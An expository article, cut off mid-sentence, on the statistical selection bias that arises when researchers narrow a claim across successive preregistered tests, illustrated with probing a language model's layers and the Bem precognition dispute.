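# Narrowing a claim after failed tests: selection bias across separately registered experiments

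## Registered tests, layers and forking paths

Narrowing means replacing a claim that failed its test with a claim about a subset of what it covered, and then testing the smaller claim. For example, after a drug fails in a trial of patients generally, the next trial might enrol only women. This is common in science and often sensible, but it introduces selection bias, because researchers choose the later claim in light of the earlier results, and a subset can look promising by luck alone. The bias is easy to miss when the researchers worked openly and wrote down every test before running it. Most of the theory for calculating it comes from statistics, and was refined during a long debate in psychology over findings that failed to replicate. The same problem arises in research on AI models, where experiments are cheap and researchers can narrow a claim several times in quick succession.

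Suppose a team claims that a language model has an internal signal for whether a statement it is processing is true, and that this signal is present in all 32 of the model's layers, the successive processing stages that turn input text into output. The team registers the claim by recording it, the analysis and the result that will count as a pass before collecting data. The test fails, but a plot of the results by layer has a bump in the middle. The team registers a new claim about the 8 layers from 13 to 20, and that test fails too. Layer 17 looked best of the 8, so the team registers a claim about layer 17 alone, and this time the test passes.

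Each of these tests, with its own claim, data and pass criterion, is a round. The team never changed the pass criterion during a round. But it chose to test layer 17 because of the results of the previous two rounds, and if the bump had been at layers 5 to 12, it would have registered those layers instead. A 32-layer model has 25 possible bands of 8 adjacent layers, and any of them could have looked best.

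### What the team measures

At each layer, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations at one layer. If the probe does better than chance on statements it never saw in training, the activations at that layer carry information about the property, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information. In activation patching, the researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another at a chosen layer and checks whether the output changes. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations while the model runs, to push its behaviour in some direction. All of these methods can produce one result per layer, so researchers can easily see which layers look best.

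An evaluation consists of a set of tasks and a scoring rule, and it measures what a model can do or tends to do without examining its internals. A claim based on an evaluation narrows from all tasks to some of them, just as the claim made by the team above narrows from all layers to some.

The team in the example uses probes to classify statements, and guessing would get 50% of them right. In the first round, the team tests whether probe accuracy averaged over all 32 layers is above 50%. In the next round it tests the average over 8 layers, and in the last it tests layer 17 alone.

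### What a pass means

The null hypothesis is normally that there is no effect. At layer 17, it is that the probe does no better than guessing. If the probe classifies 527 of 1,000 new statements correctly, the p-value is 0.047, because a probe that was only guessing would do at least that well about 4.7% of the time. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption of the statistical model, including the null hypothesis, were correct.

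For Greenland and colleagues, "every assumption" includes assumptions about how the analysis was conducted, such as that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. A small p-value means that the data would be unusual if all the assumptions held, but it does not show which one failed. It may be small because the signal is real, or because somebody picked the test for its small p-value.

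A cut-off fixed in advance, usually 0.05, turns the p-value into a pass or a fail. If the test is used many times when the null hypothesis is true and the other assumptions hold, the false positive rate is the share of those uses that pass. With a cut-off of 0.05, it is at most 5%. This does not mean that a given pass has a 5% chance of being wrong, nor is the p-value the probability that chance produced the result. Greenland and colleagues include both misreadings in their list of errors. Even *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), an *American Scientist* article warning against careless use of p-values, opens by defining them in the second way.

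Statistical power is the probability that a test passes when a particular effect is real. In the example, the test passes if the probe gets at least 527 answers correct. If the probe's true accuracy is 55%, the test will pass about 93% of the time. If it is 52%, the test will pass only about a third of the time, even though the signal exists. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the signal is absent. Greenland and colleagues point out that five studies with p = 0.10, which would each fail at the usual cut-off, combine to an overall p-value of 0.01.

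Averaging makes this worse for broad claims. Suppose layer 17 has a true accuracy of 55% and the other 31 layers are at 50%. The average is then about 50.2% over all layers and about 50.6% over the band. Both of the team's broad tests would more likely than not fail, and narrowing the claim would have led the team to the right layer. The failures in the example are therefore equally consistent with a real local signal that the average diluted and with a chance result that the team pursued by narrowing its claim.

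Preregistration means recording the claim, the analysis and the pass criterion before seeing the data. A test recorded this way is a registered test. The record lets readers check the assumption about how the analysis was conducted by comparing what the researchers did with what they had committed to.

### Four ways to arrive at a test

How much that record is worth depends on how the researchers came to choose their test. The standard account is by two statistically minded critics of psychology, Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*. They write y for the data, T for the test statistic and φ for the bundle of choices that settle which test to run: which cases to exclude, which variables to control for, which comparison to focus on. In the running example φ is the choice of layers. They distinguish four procedures:

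1. **A fixed test, T(y).** There is only one test to run, and the researcher runs it.
2. **A pre-chosen test, T(y; φ).** Many tests were possible, and the researcher settled on φ in advance. The team picks layers 13 to 20 before it has any data.
3. **A data-dependent test, T(y; φ(y)).** The researcher runs a single test, but would have run another had the data come out differently. The team looks at the plot, sees the bump at layers 13 to 20, and tests that band on the data in the plot.
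4. **Fishing, T(y; φⱼ) for j = 1, …, J.** The researcher runs J tests and reports the best one, T(y; φ_best(y)). The team tests all 25 bands and publishes the one with the smallest p-value.

The data-dependent test causes trouble because it feels like a pre-chosen one. According to Gelman and Loken, researchers criticised for such a test think they are being accused of fishing, truthfully deny it, and conclude that they chose their test in advance. Yet a team that tests one band after looking at the plot may end up with the same band and p-value that it would have found by trying all 25. The analyses it would have run on other data are its forking paths, and they count towards the error rate even though nobody ran them.

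Gelman and Loken concede that it is somewhat paradoxical to hold researchers to account for tests they never performed. They reply that this comes with the p-value, which is a statement about what would have happened with other data. A researcher who uses a p-value therefore has to accept questions about those other data too. When a student wanted to call the problem multiple testing, Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, renamed it "multiple potential testing".

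### Where a narrowing series falls

A narrowing series does not sit neatly in the list, because it has several sets of data. Write y₁, y₂ and y₃ for the data of the team's rounds. The opening choice, all 32 layers, depends on nothing. The band depends on the results of the opening round, so it is φ₂(y₁). The single layer depends on both earlier rounds, and the last test is

T(y₃; φ₃(y₁, y₂)).

The team fixed each test before that test's data came in, but every test after the first depended on earlier data. It now matters whether y₃ is fresh, meaning that it was not used to choose the claim.

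Suppose the team gathers 1,000 new statements for every round. When the last round starts, y₁ and y₂ are already known and φ₃ is fixed, so the team will test layer 17 whatever the new statements show. If the null hypothesis is true at layer 17, the test passes at most 5% of the time, however the earlier rounds turned out. The last test is therefore pre-chosen within its own round, and its p-value keeps its ordinary meaning there. But the full series gave the team three chances to pass a test instead of one, and statisticians disagree about whether the team should correct for that.

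Now suppose the team uses the same 1,000 statements throughout. Then y₁, y₂ and y₃ are all the same y, and the last test is T(y; φ₃(y, y)), which is a data-dependent test. The team saw layer 17's accuracy on its first plot. Registering the claim afterwards does not lower the error rate, because the team had already seen the data that would decide the test when it wrote the claim. Rubin likewise says that forking paths occur when researchers choose their analyses using information from their own sample.

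Gelman and Loken discuss a case close to this shared-data version. Petersen and colleagues studied whether men with stronger arms hold different views on the redistribution of wealth. They reported no significant effect among men in general, but a stronger link between arm circumference and opposition to redistribution among men of high socioeconomic status. Gelman and Loken think it perfectly reasonable to look at subgroups when the overall pattern fails to appear, and say they have often done so. But they object to reading the subgroup's p-value as if the subgroup had been planned, since a different subgroup (men with older siblings, for example) would have fit the theory just as well.

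### A restricted claim that felt fixed in advance

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns precognition. In 2011 the Cornell psychologist Daryl Bem published *Feeling the Future*, which described nine experiments on whether future events can influence people's present responses. In Experiment 1, participants saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. Bem claimed an effect only for erotic pictures. Over 100 sessions, participants found these 53.1% of the time (p = 0.01), compared with 49.8% for the non-erotic ones, as The Cornell Daily Sun's *Psychic Precognition May Exist, Cornell Study Finds* (2010) reported before the paper came out.

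Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why psychologists must change the way they analyze their data*, objected that the analysis was partly exploratory. Gelman and Loken listed other results that could have counted as success. Participants might have beaten chance on all pictures together, or done better on the non-erotic ones, which could have been explained by the erotic ones being a distraction. Better performance in the second half of the session could have been attributed to learning, and better performance in the first half to fatigue. Men might have done well with erotic pictures and women with romantic ones.

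Bem and the statisticians Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson replied in a passage that Gelman and Loken quote. They wrote that the hypothesis had been about erotic pictures from the start and came from earlier "presentiment" experiments, in which people showed bodily arousal a few seconds before an erotic image but not before a calm one. They said that Bem had included the non-erotic pictures to leave a further question open, and that the hypothesis "was not formulated from a post hoc exploration of the data". In their published reply, *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* (2011), they added that four of the nine experiments replicated others in the set.

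Bem has a point. If the restriction to erotic pictures came from other people's earlier experiments, then Bem tested it on fresh data, and that kind of narrowing is harmless. Gelman and Loken say they have no reason to disbelieve the account of Bem's motives, but they answer that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. A hit rate significantly *below* chance would also have fit the idea of anomalous arousal, on the reasoning that arousal interferes with precognition. Bem may have meant to run only one test, but without a registration neither readers nor, perhaps, Bem could know what he would have done with different data.

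Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) later repeated Experiment 1 as a registered test, reported in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*. Twenty-nine experts, 15 proponents of the ESP interpretation and 14 opponents, agreed on the protocol. With the claim about erotic pictures fixed beforehand, the hit rate was 49.89%.

A further replication project produced a real chain of rounds that began with the outcome Gelman and Loken had imagined. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol of the transparent psi project*, registered a one-sided test for a hit rate above 50%. The test failed, with a rate of 49.48% over 37,836 trials (p = 0.979). A two-sided test, which counts deviations in either direction, gave p = 0.042 on the same trials, and this was the only one of six conditions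 to stand out. The team then registered the two-sided claim, which passed on 127,000 new trials (49.65%, p = 0.013). They registered it again for another 217,800 trials, and it failed (50.07%, p = 0.496).

Strictly, this is not narrowing, because the claim changed direction instead of shrinking. But as in narrowing, a registered test failed, and a striking result left in its data became the basis for a new claim. Walleczek and colleagues note that a believer could read the below-chance result as "precognitive avoidance", though they find a false positive more plausible. Their middle round was a legitimate pre-chosen test on fresh data, and it passed. If they had stopped there, the record would have looked much like the team's at layer 17.

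### Neighbouring practices

Narrowing is easily confused with p-hacking, which usually means trying one analysis after another on the same data until some p-value falls below the cut-off (fishing, in the sense above). A team that narrows with fresh data runs one analysis per round and accepts each result. Narrowing becomes similar to p-hacking if the team publishes only its last round, because readers then see a single registered success and can't know about the failures. It also has a similar effect when the rounds share data. In their glossary entry *Garden of forking paths*, Azevedo and Elsherif distinguish p-hacking from forking paths by intent, but acknowledge that the unintended version can distort results just as much.

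HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known") means presenting a claim that the data suggested as though it had come first, and counting those data as its support. The team formed its claim about layer 17 after seeing the results of earlier rounds, and reported this. If the claim is tested on fresh data, it still comes before its own test. Walleczek and colleagues use the term "post-confirmatory hypothesizing" for the version that starts from a failed registered test, in which investigators get a null result, try new hypotheses on the same data, and report whichever one comes out significant as a new effect. A series of narrowed claims tested on shared data is a case of this, no matter how many registrations accompany it.

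Openly labelled exploration carries no guarantee about error rates, so a team can publish the 32-layer plot and suggest layer 17 as a lead to test without applying a correction. Gelman and Loken recommend pairing such work with a registered replication, citing a study of political attitudes and perception by Nosek, Spies and Motyl. The study found a large, significant effect. The team then collected a new sample under a fixed protocol, with over 99% power based on the first estimate, and got p = 0.59. Both experiments tested the same claim, so the second result counted directly against the first. In a narrowing series the claim changes every time, so a failure across 32 layers doesn't settle whether layer 17 carries the signal.

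## How narrowing raises the chance of a false positive

When a claim about 32 layers fails, its relevance to layer 17 depends on what the team meant by the claim. "The signal is present in all 32 layers" could mean that the layers carry it on average, that every layer carries it, or, read loosely, that at least one does. Each reading has a different null hypothesis and needs a different test, and narrowing changes each one differently.

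### Average, every, some

The true effects at the 32 layers are θ₁, …, θ₃₂. For a probe, θ is its true accuracy minus 50%.

| Reading | Claim | Null hypothesis | Effect of narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | The mean of the θs is above zero | The mean is zero or less | A different claim |
| Every | Each θ is above zero | At least one layer has no effect | A weaker claim |
| Some | At least one θ is above zero | No layer has an effect | A stronger claim |

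Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, treats a null hypothesis as the set of all possible states of affairs in which it is true. The null of the "some" claim is then the intersection of the 32 single-layer nulls, and statisticians call it the global null. The null of the "every" claim is their union, because that null is true if even one layer has no effect.

If every one of the 32 layers carries the signal, then so do layers 13 to 20, and so does layer 17. Narrowing an "every" claim therefore makes it weaker and more likely to be true. A failed test of the broad claim doesn't count against the narrow one, since a single layer without the signal at the bottom of the network would make the broad claim false without affecting the narrow one. For "some" claims, the narrow version implies the broad one, because if layer 17 carries the signal, then some layer does.

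A positive average effect across all layers does not imply a positive average across a subset of them, or vice versa. Suppose the team is steering the model, so that effects can be negative. If the effect is +5 at layer 17 and −1 at each of the other 31 layers, the overall average is negative. If the effect is zero at layer 17 and +1 at every other layer, the overall average is positive. A team that moves from the average of 32 layers to the average of 8 is therefore testing a different claim, even though the 8 are among the 32.

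The team in the example tested averages of probe accuracies, which complicates what a significant result shows. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, examined brain-scan studies that train a classifier on each person's scans and test whether the mean accuracy across people is above chance. An estimated accuracy can fall below 50% by bad luck, but they argue that a true accuracy can't, because it measures how much information the scans carry, and information can't be negative. They make an exception for classifiers trained on one pair of conditions and tested on another. If so, the true mean can be 50% only if every person's true accuracy is 50%, so a significant result shows only that some people have the effect.

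The same reasoning applies to layers. If no layer can truly be below 50%, then the average over the 32 layers is above 50% exactly when some layer is above 50%. The team's opening claim was therefore the weakest it could have made about those layers, although it sounded broad. The later claim about layer 17 was stronger, even though people who call a claim narrower usually mean that it asserts less. Anybody who believes the final result has to conclude that both earlier tests missed a real effect, which is quite possible given how much averaging dilutes a local signal.

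### Testing "every layer"

A team that does mean "every layer" can use the intersection-union test, which Roger Berger introduced in 1982. The team tests each layer separately at the 5% level and accepts the claim only if all 32 tests pass, meaning that the largest of the 32 p-values is at most 0.05.

The 32 tests need no correction, because the team accepts the claim only if every layer passes. Suppose the claim is false because layer 9 has no effect. The team can then accept it wrongly only if layer 9 passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other 31 layers to pass can only lower that rate. *Familial inference* (2022) restates Berger's general result that the combined test has an error rate of at most α if each separate test does. The layers needn't be independent, as *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic* (Nichols, Brett and colleagues, 2005) notes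 for brain imaging.

The 5% is a worst case. According to Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, the test has exactly its stated error rate in the extreme case where one layer lacks the effect and all the others have it, and it becomes more conservative as more layers lack the effect. If two layers are independent and neither has the effect, both pass only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) uses this case to show how cautious the test can be.

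This caution reduces the test's power. A probe with a true accuracy of 55% passes at any one layer about 93% of the time. If all 32 layers had that accuracy and their results were independent, all 32 would pass only about 10% of the time (0.93³²). With 8 layers, all would pass about 56% of the time. So narrowing a *true* "every" claim raises its chance of passing simply because there are fewer tests to fail.

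Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, tested 45 small language models trained on speech addressed to children, five for each of nine combinations of model size and training length. The registered criteria required a result to hold in every combination. One hypothesis was that a model becomes steadily more likely to produce a noun the more often the preceding text has used it to name something. To confirm it, more than half of the test cases in each combination had to show a strictly rising pattern. Eight combinations met the criterion. In the ninth, which had the largest models and the longest training, 12 of 25 cases showed the pattern, and Cacioli reported the hypothesis as "partially confirmed".

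Strictly, the "every" claim failed, and "partially confirmed" is in effect a new claim about eight combinations chosen using the same data. The failure does look systematic, because the share of rising cases generally fell as models got larger and were trained for longer. A sensible next step would be to register a claim restricted to smaller models and test it on new models.

Researchers also make the opposite mistake, testing whether an effect holds in at least one case and reporting that it holds in all of them. Nichols and colleagues documented this in neuroimaging studies looking for brain areas that respond to both task A and task B. A widely used software package compared the weaker of the two responses with the values it would take if neither task had any effect, so a significant result meant that at least one task had an effect. They surveyed recent practice and found that researchers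 very often took it to mean that both did.

The test for "some" is called a union-intersection test, which is easily confused with the intersection-union test. Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, corrected blog commenters who had credited Berger with the wrong one. A union-intersection test needs only one pass, so every extra layer adds another opportunity for a false positive, and the separate tests need error rates below 5% to keep the overall rate at 5%. A valid pass supports the claim that there is a signal somewhere in the set, but doesn't identify the layer.

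### Three rounds with fresh data

Suppose the model has no signal at any layer, so that every claim in the series is false. The team tests averages at the 5% level, collects new statements for each round and stops at the first pass. The opening round passes 5% of the time. The next round takes place in the other 95% of cases and passes in 5% of those, which adds 4.75%. The last round adds 4.51%. In total, the series produces a false positive with probability

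1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

Hemerik derives the general formula for the chance of at least one false positive in m independent tests, 1 − (1 − α)^m. With α = 0.05, the chance is 51.2% after 14 rounds, so a team willing to run that many will more likely than not find a "signal" in a model that has none. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, applies the same calculation to trials that measure several outcomes. If the chance of a false result in the drug's favour is 2.5% for each outcome, it rises to about 5% for two independent outcomes, 7% for three and 22% for ten.

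The plot of results by layer does not affect this calculation. The series would still have had an error rate of 14.3% if the team had chosen layer 17 at random. Fresh data remove the effect of selection, so only the effect of making several attempts remains. The final test still has a 5% chance of passing wrongly once the team has reached it, while 14.3% is the chance that the series passes wrongly at some point.

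For "every" claims, the total error rate depends on which layers have a signal. If the layers are independent and none has a signal, an intersection-union test of 32 layers or of 8 almost never passes, so nearly all of the error comes from the last round and the total is barely above 5%. The worst case is a model with a strong signal in every layer except layer 17, tested by a team whose claims all include layer 17. Each round's result then depends on that one layer, and the total is again 14.3%. This case is unlikely, though, because a team that narrows towards the best-looking layers would normally drop layer 17 after the first plot.

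### The same data in every round

The error rates are much higher if the team uses the same 1,000 statements throughout. To keep the arithmetic simple, divide the 32 layers into four separate bands of 8, and suppose that the results at different layers are independent. There is still no signal anywhere. The team looks at the plot, registers a claim about the best-looking band and tests it on the statements behind the plot. The best-looking band passes whenever any of the four would, and the probability of that is

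1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%.

If the team goes straight to the best-looking of the 32 layers, the probability is

1 − 0.95³² = 80.6%.

Registering the claim first doesn't lower either figure, because this is the data-dependent test that Gelman and Loken described.

In the original example, the bands could start at any layer, which gave 25 overlapping candidates. The chance that at least one passes is between 18.5% and the 72.3% that 25 independent bands would give. In its last round, the team took the best of the 8 layers in its chosen band, not of all 32. For 8 layers picked at random, the chance that the best one passes is 33.7%. But the best band usually ranks first because it contains one or two layers that scored high by chance, so the best layer in the best of the four bands passes a little over half the time.

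Layers are unlikely to be independent, because each works on the output of the one before it. Probes at neighbouring layers therefore tend to get the same statements right and the same ones wrong. If the layers were perfectly correlated, all 32 would pass or fail together, choosing the best one would make no difference, and the false positive rate would be 5% again. Real models lie between independence and perfect correlation. If every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.5, the best of the 32 would pass about 41% of the time, and with a correlation of 0.9, about 15% of the time. The FDA guidance likewise says that correlated outcomes should inflate the error rate less than independent ones. To estimate its own false positive rate, a team has to measure how correlated its layers are.

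Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, describes the formula for independent tests as an upper bound. This is correct when the tests tend to pass together. If one test tends to pass when another fails, the chance of a false positive can be slightly higher than the formula gives. The only upper bound that always holds is the sum of the separate error rates, which is 20% for four bands.

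### New prompts, same model

Many real series fall somewhere between fresh and reused data. The team writes new statements for every round, but it runs them through the same model, in the same template (the fixed wording around each statement), with the same random seed (the number that determines the computer's random choices, such as a probe's starting values). The statements are fresh and everything else is shared. The estimate at a given layer is then a sum:

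estimate = effect in models generally + quirk of this model + quirk of the template or seed + noise from the statements

Testing on new statements replaces only the chance variation that came from the earlier statements. If layer 17 scored highest in the first plot because of an oddity in this model's weights, that oddity will still be there in the final round, and the test may well pass because of it.

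Whether a pass caused by one model's oddity is a false positive depends on the claim. If the team claims only that this model has a signal at layer 17, the oddity is part of the claim and the pass is correct. If the claim is about language models in general, the oddity is an error, and testing any number of new statements won't remove it. Similarly, a template's quirk is an error if the claim is about how the model represents truth, but not if the claim is only about that template. Hardly anyone wants to make a claim about one random seed, so a seed's quirks are almost always errors.

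Allefeld and colleagues set out the same distinction for people. An estimated effect varies because the measurement is noisy, with variance σ₁², and because people differ, with variance σ₂². In their illustration, the average effect in the population is 1, the standard deviation between people is 4, and three individuals have true effects of −5, 1 and 8. A researcher who scanned only the third person would find a strong effect in repeated sessions, but would greatly overestimate the population average by generalizing from it. Neuroimagers call an analysis that leaves out σ₂² a fixed-effects analysis, and one that includes it a random-effects analysis.

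The resulting error can be large. Suppose a steering effect averages zero across models at every layer, and individual models differ from one another by as much as the statement noise (σ₂ = σ₁). If the team tests one layer, chosen in advance, in one model, and allows only for the statement noise, its test of a claim about models in general passes about 12% of the time instead of 5%. Using ten times as many statements raises this to about 31%, because the noise shrinks while the model's own difference from the average stays the same size. If the team instead keeps to the original number of statements, but first picks the best-looking of 32 independent layers and then tests it on new statements, the test passes about 44% of the time.

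Rubin would exclude such errors from the false positive rate, which he defines as covering only random sampling error. He classes flaws in the stimuli or testing conditions as systematic error, and says the probability of wrongly accepting a substantive claim may be considerably higher than the stated rate. This definition is reasonable, but it doesn't change the risk for a reader who wants to know whether layer 17 matters in other models.

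The remedy is to sample whatever the claim generalises over. Cacioli explored with a pilot on one such model, plus an existing model of another type, and then trained the 45 new models, with five seeds for each combination of size and training length. The seeds and sizes therefore vary, but all 45 models have the same basic design and learned from the same collection of transcripts, and the test sentences follow fixed templates. Any quirks of the design, transcripts or templates still affect the results. Because a probe's true accuracy cannot fall below 50%, an average above 50% across several models shows only that some of them have the signal. Allefeld and colleagues recommend estimating the share of the population that has the effect instead.

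### How much the best-looking layer exaggerates

Selection also inflates estimates of effect size. The usual measure of an estimate's random error is its standard error. If 32 independent layers carry no signal, the highest of their estimates will on average be 2.07 standard errors above zero, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. With 1,000 statements the standard error is 1.58 percentage points, so the highest-scoring layer of a model with no signal will score 53.3% on average, which is above the 52.7% the team needs to pass.

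On reused data, this exaggeration grows as the claim narrows. The opening claim covers all the layers, so there is no selection bias. The best of four bands is on average 1.03 standard errors too high. Each band averages 8 independent layers and has a standard error of 0.56 points, so the exaggeration is about 0.6 points. For the best single layer, it is 3.3 points. A team that keeps narrowing its claim using the same plot will see the effect get stronger at every step, even when the plot is pure noise.

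More data reduce the bias, but slowly. For the larger of two estimates whose true values are equal, *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives a bias of approximately σ/√(πn), where n is the number of observations for each estimate and σ is their standard deviation. Halving the bias therefore takes four times as much data. The standard error shrinks at the same rate, so the bias measured in standard errors stays the same. This is why a larger set of statements doesn't lower the false positive rates above when every round reuses that set.

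The bias fades when one real effect is much larger than the rest. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) includes a simulation with ten candidates, in which estimates of a large enough effect behave as though there had been no selection, because that candidate is selected almost every time. A true accuracy of 55% at layer 17 isn't quite large enough for this. If the other layers were at 50% and independent, layer 17 would have the highest accuracy on 1,000 statements about 84% of the time.

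A fresh estimate removes the bias because its error had no influence on the choice. Every estimate is the true value plus a random error, so a team that picks the highest estimate is partly picking a large positive error. If the team reuses the same statements, the final estimate includes the error that put layer 17 at the top of the plot. On new statements the error averages zero, so the 53.3% from the model with no signal drops back to an average of 50%. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that a sample average is very likely to be close to the truth for a question fixed in advance, but that this no longer holds once the question depends on the sample.

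Pooling 1,000 old statements with 1,000 new ones brings back half of the bias. In the model with no signal, the chosen layer then averages 51.6%, and an ordinary test on the pooled data passes about 41% of the time.

Even with fresh data, reporting the accuracy at layer 17 only when the test passes exaggerates it on average, because the team is again selecting high estimates. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that estimates that clear a threshold overstate the effect on average, and by a larger factor when power is low. In the example, if the probe's true accuracy is 52%, the results that pass average about 53.7%, which nearly doubles the effect. If it is 55%, they average 55.2%. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with only 6% power, in which significant results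 overstated the effect 9.7 times and had the wrong sign 24% of the time. The team can avoid this bias by reporting the estimate whether or not the test passes.

Inflated estimates can also prolong a series, because researchers use them to plan the next round. The *Practical Guide* describes a drug that seems to cut the rate of some bad outcome by 35%, so the researchers decide that 500 patients will be enough for the follow-up trial. The true reduction is only 8%, so the trial is far too small and it fails. Similarly, a team that accepted 53.3% as the true accuracy would calculate that about 1,400 new statements gave it an 80% chance of passing. If the true accuracy were 51%, its chance would be less than one in five. The test would probably fail even though the signal was real, and the team might then narrow the claim again, perhaps to one kind of statement. The replication by Nosek, Spies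 and Motyl may have had the same problem. If their first estimate was inflated, the replication had less power than they calculated, and its failure is weaker evidence against the effect.

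## Telling a real local effect from a lucky subset

Narrowing a claim gives a team extra chances of a false positive, but it can also recover a true claim that the original test was unlikely to support. A real signal at one layer and chance variation can look the same on the first plot, since both appear as a peak above a weak average.

### Why an average misses a local signal

Suppose that the true effect at layer 17 is four standard errors and that the other 31 layers have no effect. With 1,000 statements, this means a true probe accuracy of about 56.3%. If the errors at different layers are independent, averaging over 32 layers divides the effect by 32 but the standard error only by √32. The expected average is then

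4/√32 ≈ 0.71 standard errors above chance.

A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an estimate of at least 1.645 standard errors, which the average reaches only about 17% of the time. Testing the right band of 8 layers raises the power to about 41%, and testing layer 17 alone raises it to about 99%.

The team could have avoided the problem in the first round by testing every layer separately with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of layers to give 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. The 32 error rates add up to 5%, so the chance of any false positive is at most 5%. Layer 17 would have to score about 2.95 standard errors above chance, which it would do about 85% of the time. This scan uses the same statements as the average and has the same limit on false positives, but it has five times the power and also identifies the layer.

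The team should therefore expect a test of the average to fail whether or not layer 17 carries a signal. The test fails 95% of the time if there is no signal and 83% of the time if there is one, so a failure multiplies the odds of "no signal" by only 0.95/0.83, or about 1.15. Someone who started at 50% for "no signal" should now be at about 53%. The strongest argument for narrowing is that dropping the question would mean giving up on a signal the test had little chance of detecting. The argument is stronger still if the layers are correlated, because errors that layers share don't cancel out in an average. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of layers, the power of the average falls to about 7%, while the scan still finds layer 17 at least 85% of the time.

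The average is a better test than the scan when a weak signal is spread across all the layers. If each of 32 layers has an effect of half a standard error, the average has about 88% power and the scan only about 20%. So if a team registered the average because it expected a weak signal everywhere, a failed test is evidence against that idea. Failure is about eight times as likely if there is no signal as if there is a spread-out signal of that size. The team can reasonably look for a local signal next, but it should say that its original idea did badly.

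Narrowing also recovers most of the lost power. With an effect of four standard errors, layer 17 will have the highest score on the first plot about 96% of the time, and a test of that layer on 1,000 fresh statements will then almost certainly pass. But the two tests use 2,000 statements in total, and a scan of all 32 layers on that many statements would have found the signal more than 99% of the time. Narrowing can make up for a poor first test, but it is no better than starting with a good one. A team that doesn't know whether to expect a local or a spread-out signal can plan for both from the start.

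### What a narrower claim forbids

Low power explains how an effect can be real even though a test missed it, but it doesn't answer the older worry that people can save any claim by dropping the parts that failed. The philosopher Karl Popper quotes the chemist Joseph Black: "A nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena."

In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Popper proposes that scientists may add a new hypothesis to save a theory only if the theory then rules out more possible observations than before. He approves of Pauli's exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons in an atom from being in the same state. He disapproves of FitzGerald and Lorentz's hypothesis that moving bodies contract slightly. He argued that it had no testable consequences and only made the theory agree with an experiment that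 had gone against it. Popper later accepted that the contraction hypothesis was testable, which shows that his rule can be hard to apply.

Whether narrowing a claim passes Popper's rule depends on how the original claim is read. Going from "every layer" to layer 17 weakens the claim, which the rule counts as a retreat, but going from "some layer" to layer 17 strengthens it, which counts as a gain. The team's probe averages amounted to a "some layer" claim, so its narrowing passes.

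A team that picked layer 17 out of pure noise would also satisfy Popper's rule, because its claim would be just as specific and just as easy to refute. A team can use the rule to decide whether a narrower claim is worth testing, but not whether it is true. Popper treats a rescued theory as a new system that scientists have to judge afresh, so any evidence for the broader claim doesn't count as support for the claim about layer 17.

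The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the discovery of Neptune as Popper's model of a good rescue. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the orbit predicted by Newton's laws. They kept the laws, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet had to be. Observers found it in 1846. The philosopher John Worrall points out that the new planet was ad hoc in the ordinary sense, since Adams and Leverrier introduced it to explain the failure. But it also added content to the theory. A hypothesis can therefore be devised to explain a failed prediction and still be good science, provided that it makes predictions about observations nobody has made yet.

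"Layer 17 only" predicts that the probe will beat chance at layer 17 on new statements. This is a real prediction, since a lucky layer will fail it 95% of the time, but it only predicts the same result again. By contrast, astronomers used irregularities in Uranus's orbit to predict a different kind of observation, the position of a new planet, Neptune.

The word "only" adds the prediction that the other 31 layers carry no signal, or too little to matter. The failed rounds don't establish this, because a test can fail for lack of power. Even if a single layer's true accuracy were exactly 50%, the team would need about 5,400 statements to have a 90% chance of showing that it is below 52%. The prediction is also risky, because layer 18 works on the output of layer 17, so a real signal at layer 17 would probably leave traces at layer 18. A single layer with high accuracy between two neighbours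 at chance is typical of noise. A hump across several layers is harder to interpret, because neighbouring layers can also share their errors.

The team can make other predictions only if it has some idea *why* the signal is at layer 17. If truth is represented about halfway through the network, a similar model with 64 layers should have the signal near layer 34. If the model uses the signal, steering at layer 17 should change its answers more than steering at layer 5. A team that chose layer 17 only because it scored high on the plot has no grounds for either prediction.

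### Exceptions and reasons

In *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos examined what people do when they find exceptions to a general claim. The book is a dialogue between a teacher and a class about polyhedra, solids with flat faces. The class starts from the conjecture that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. This holds for a cube, where 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 4.

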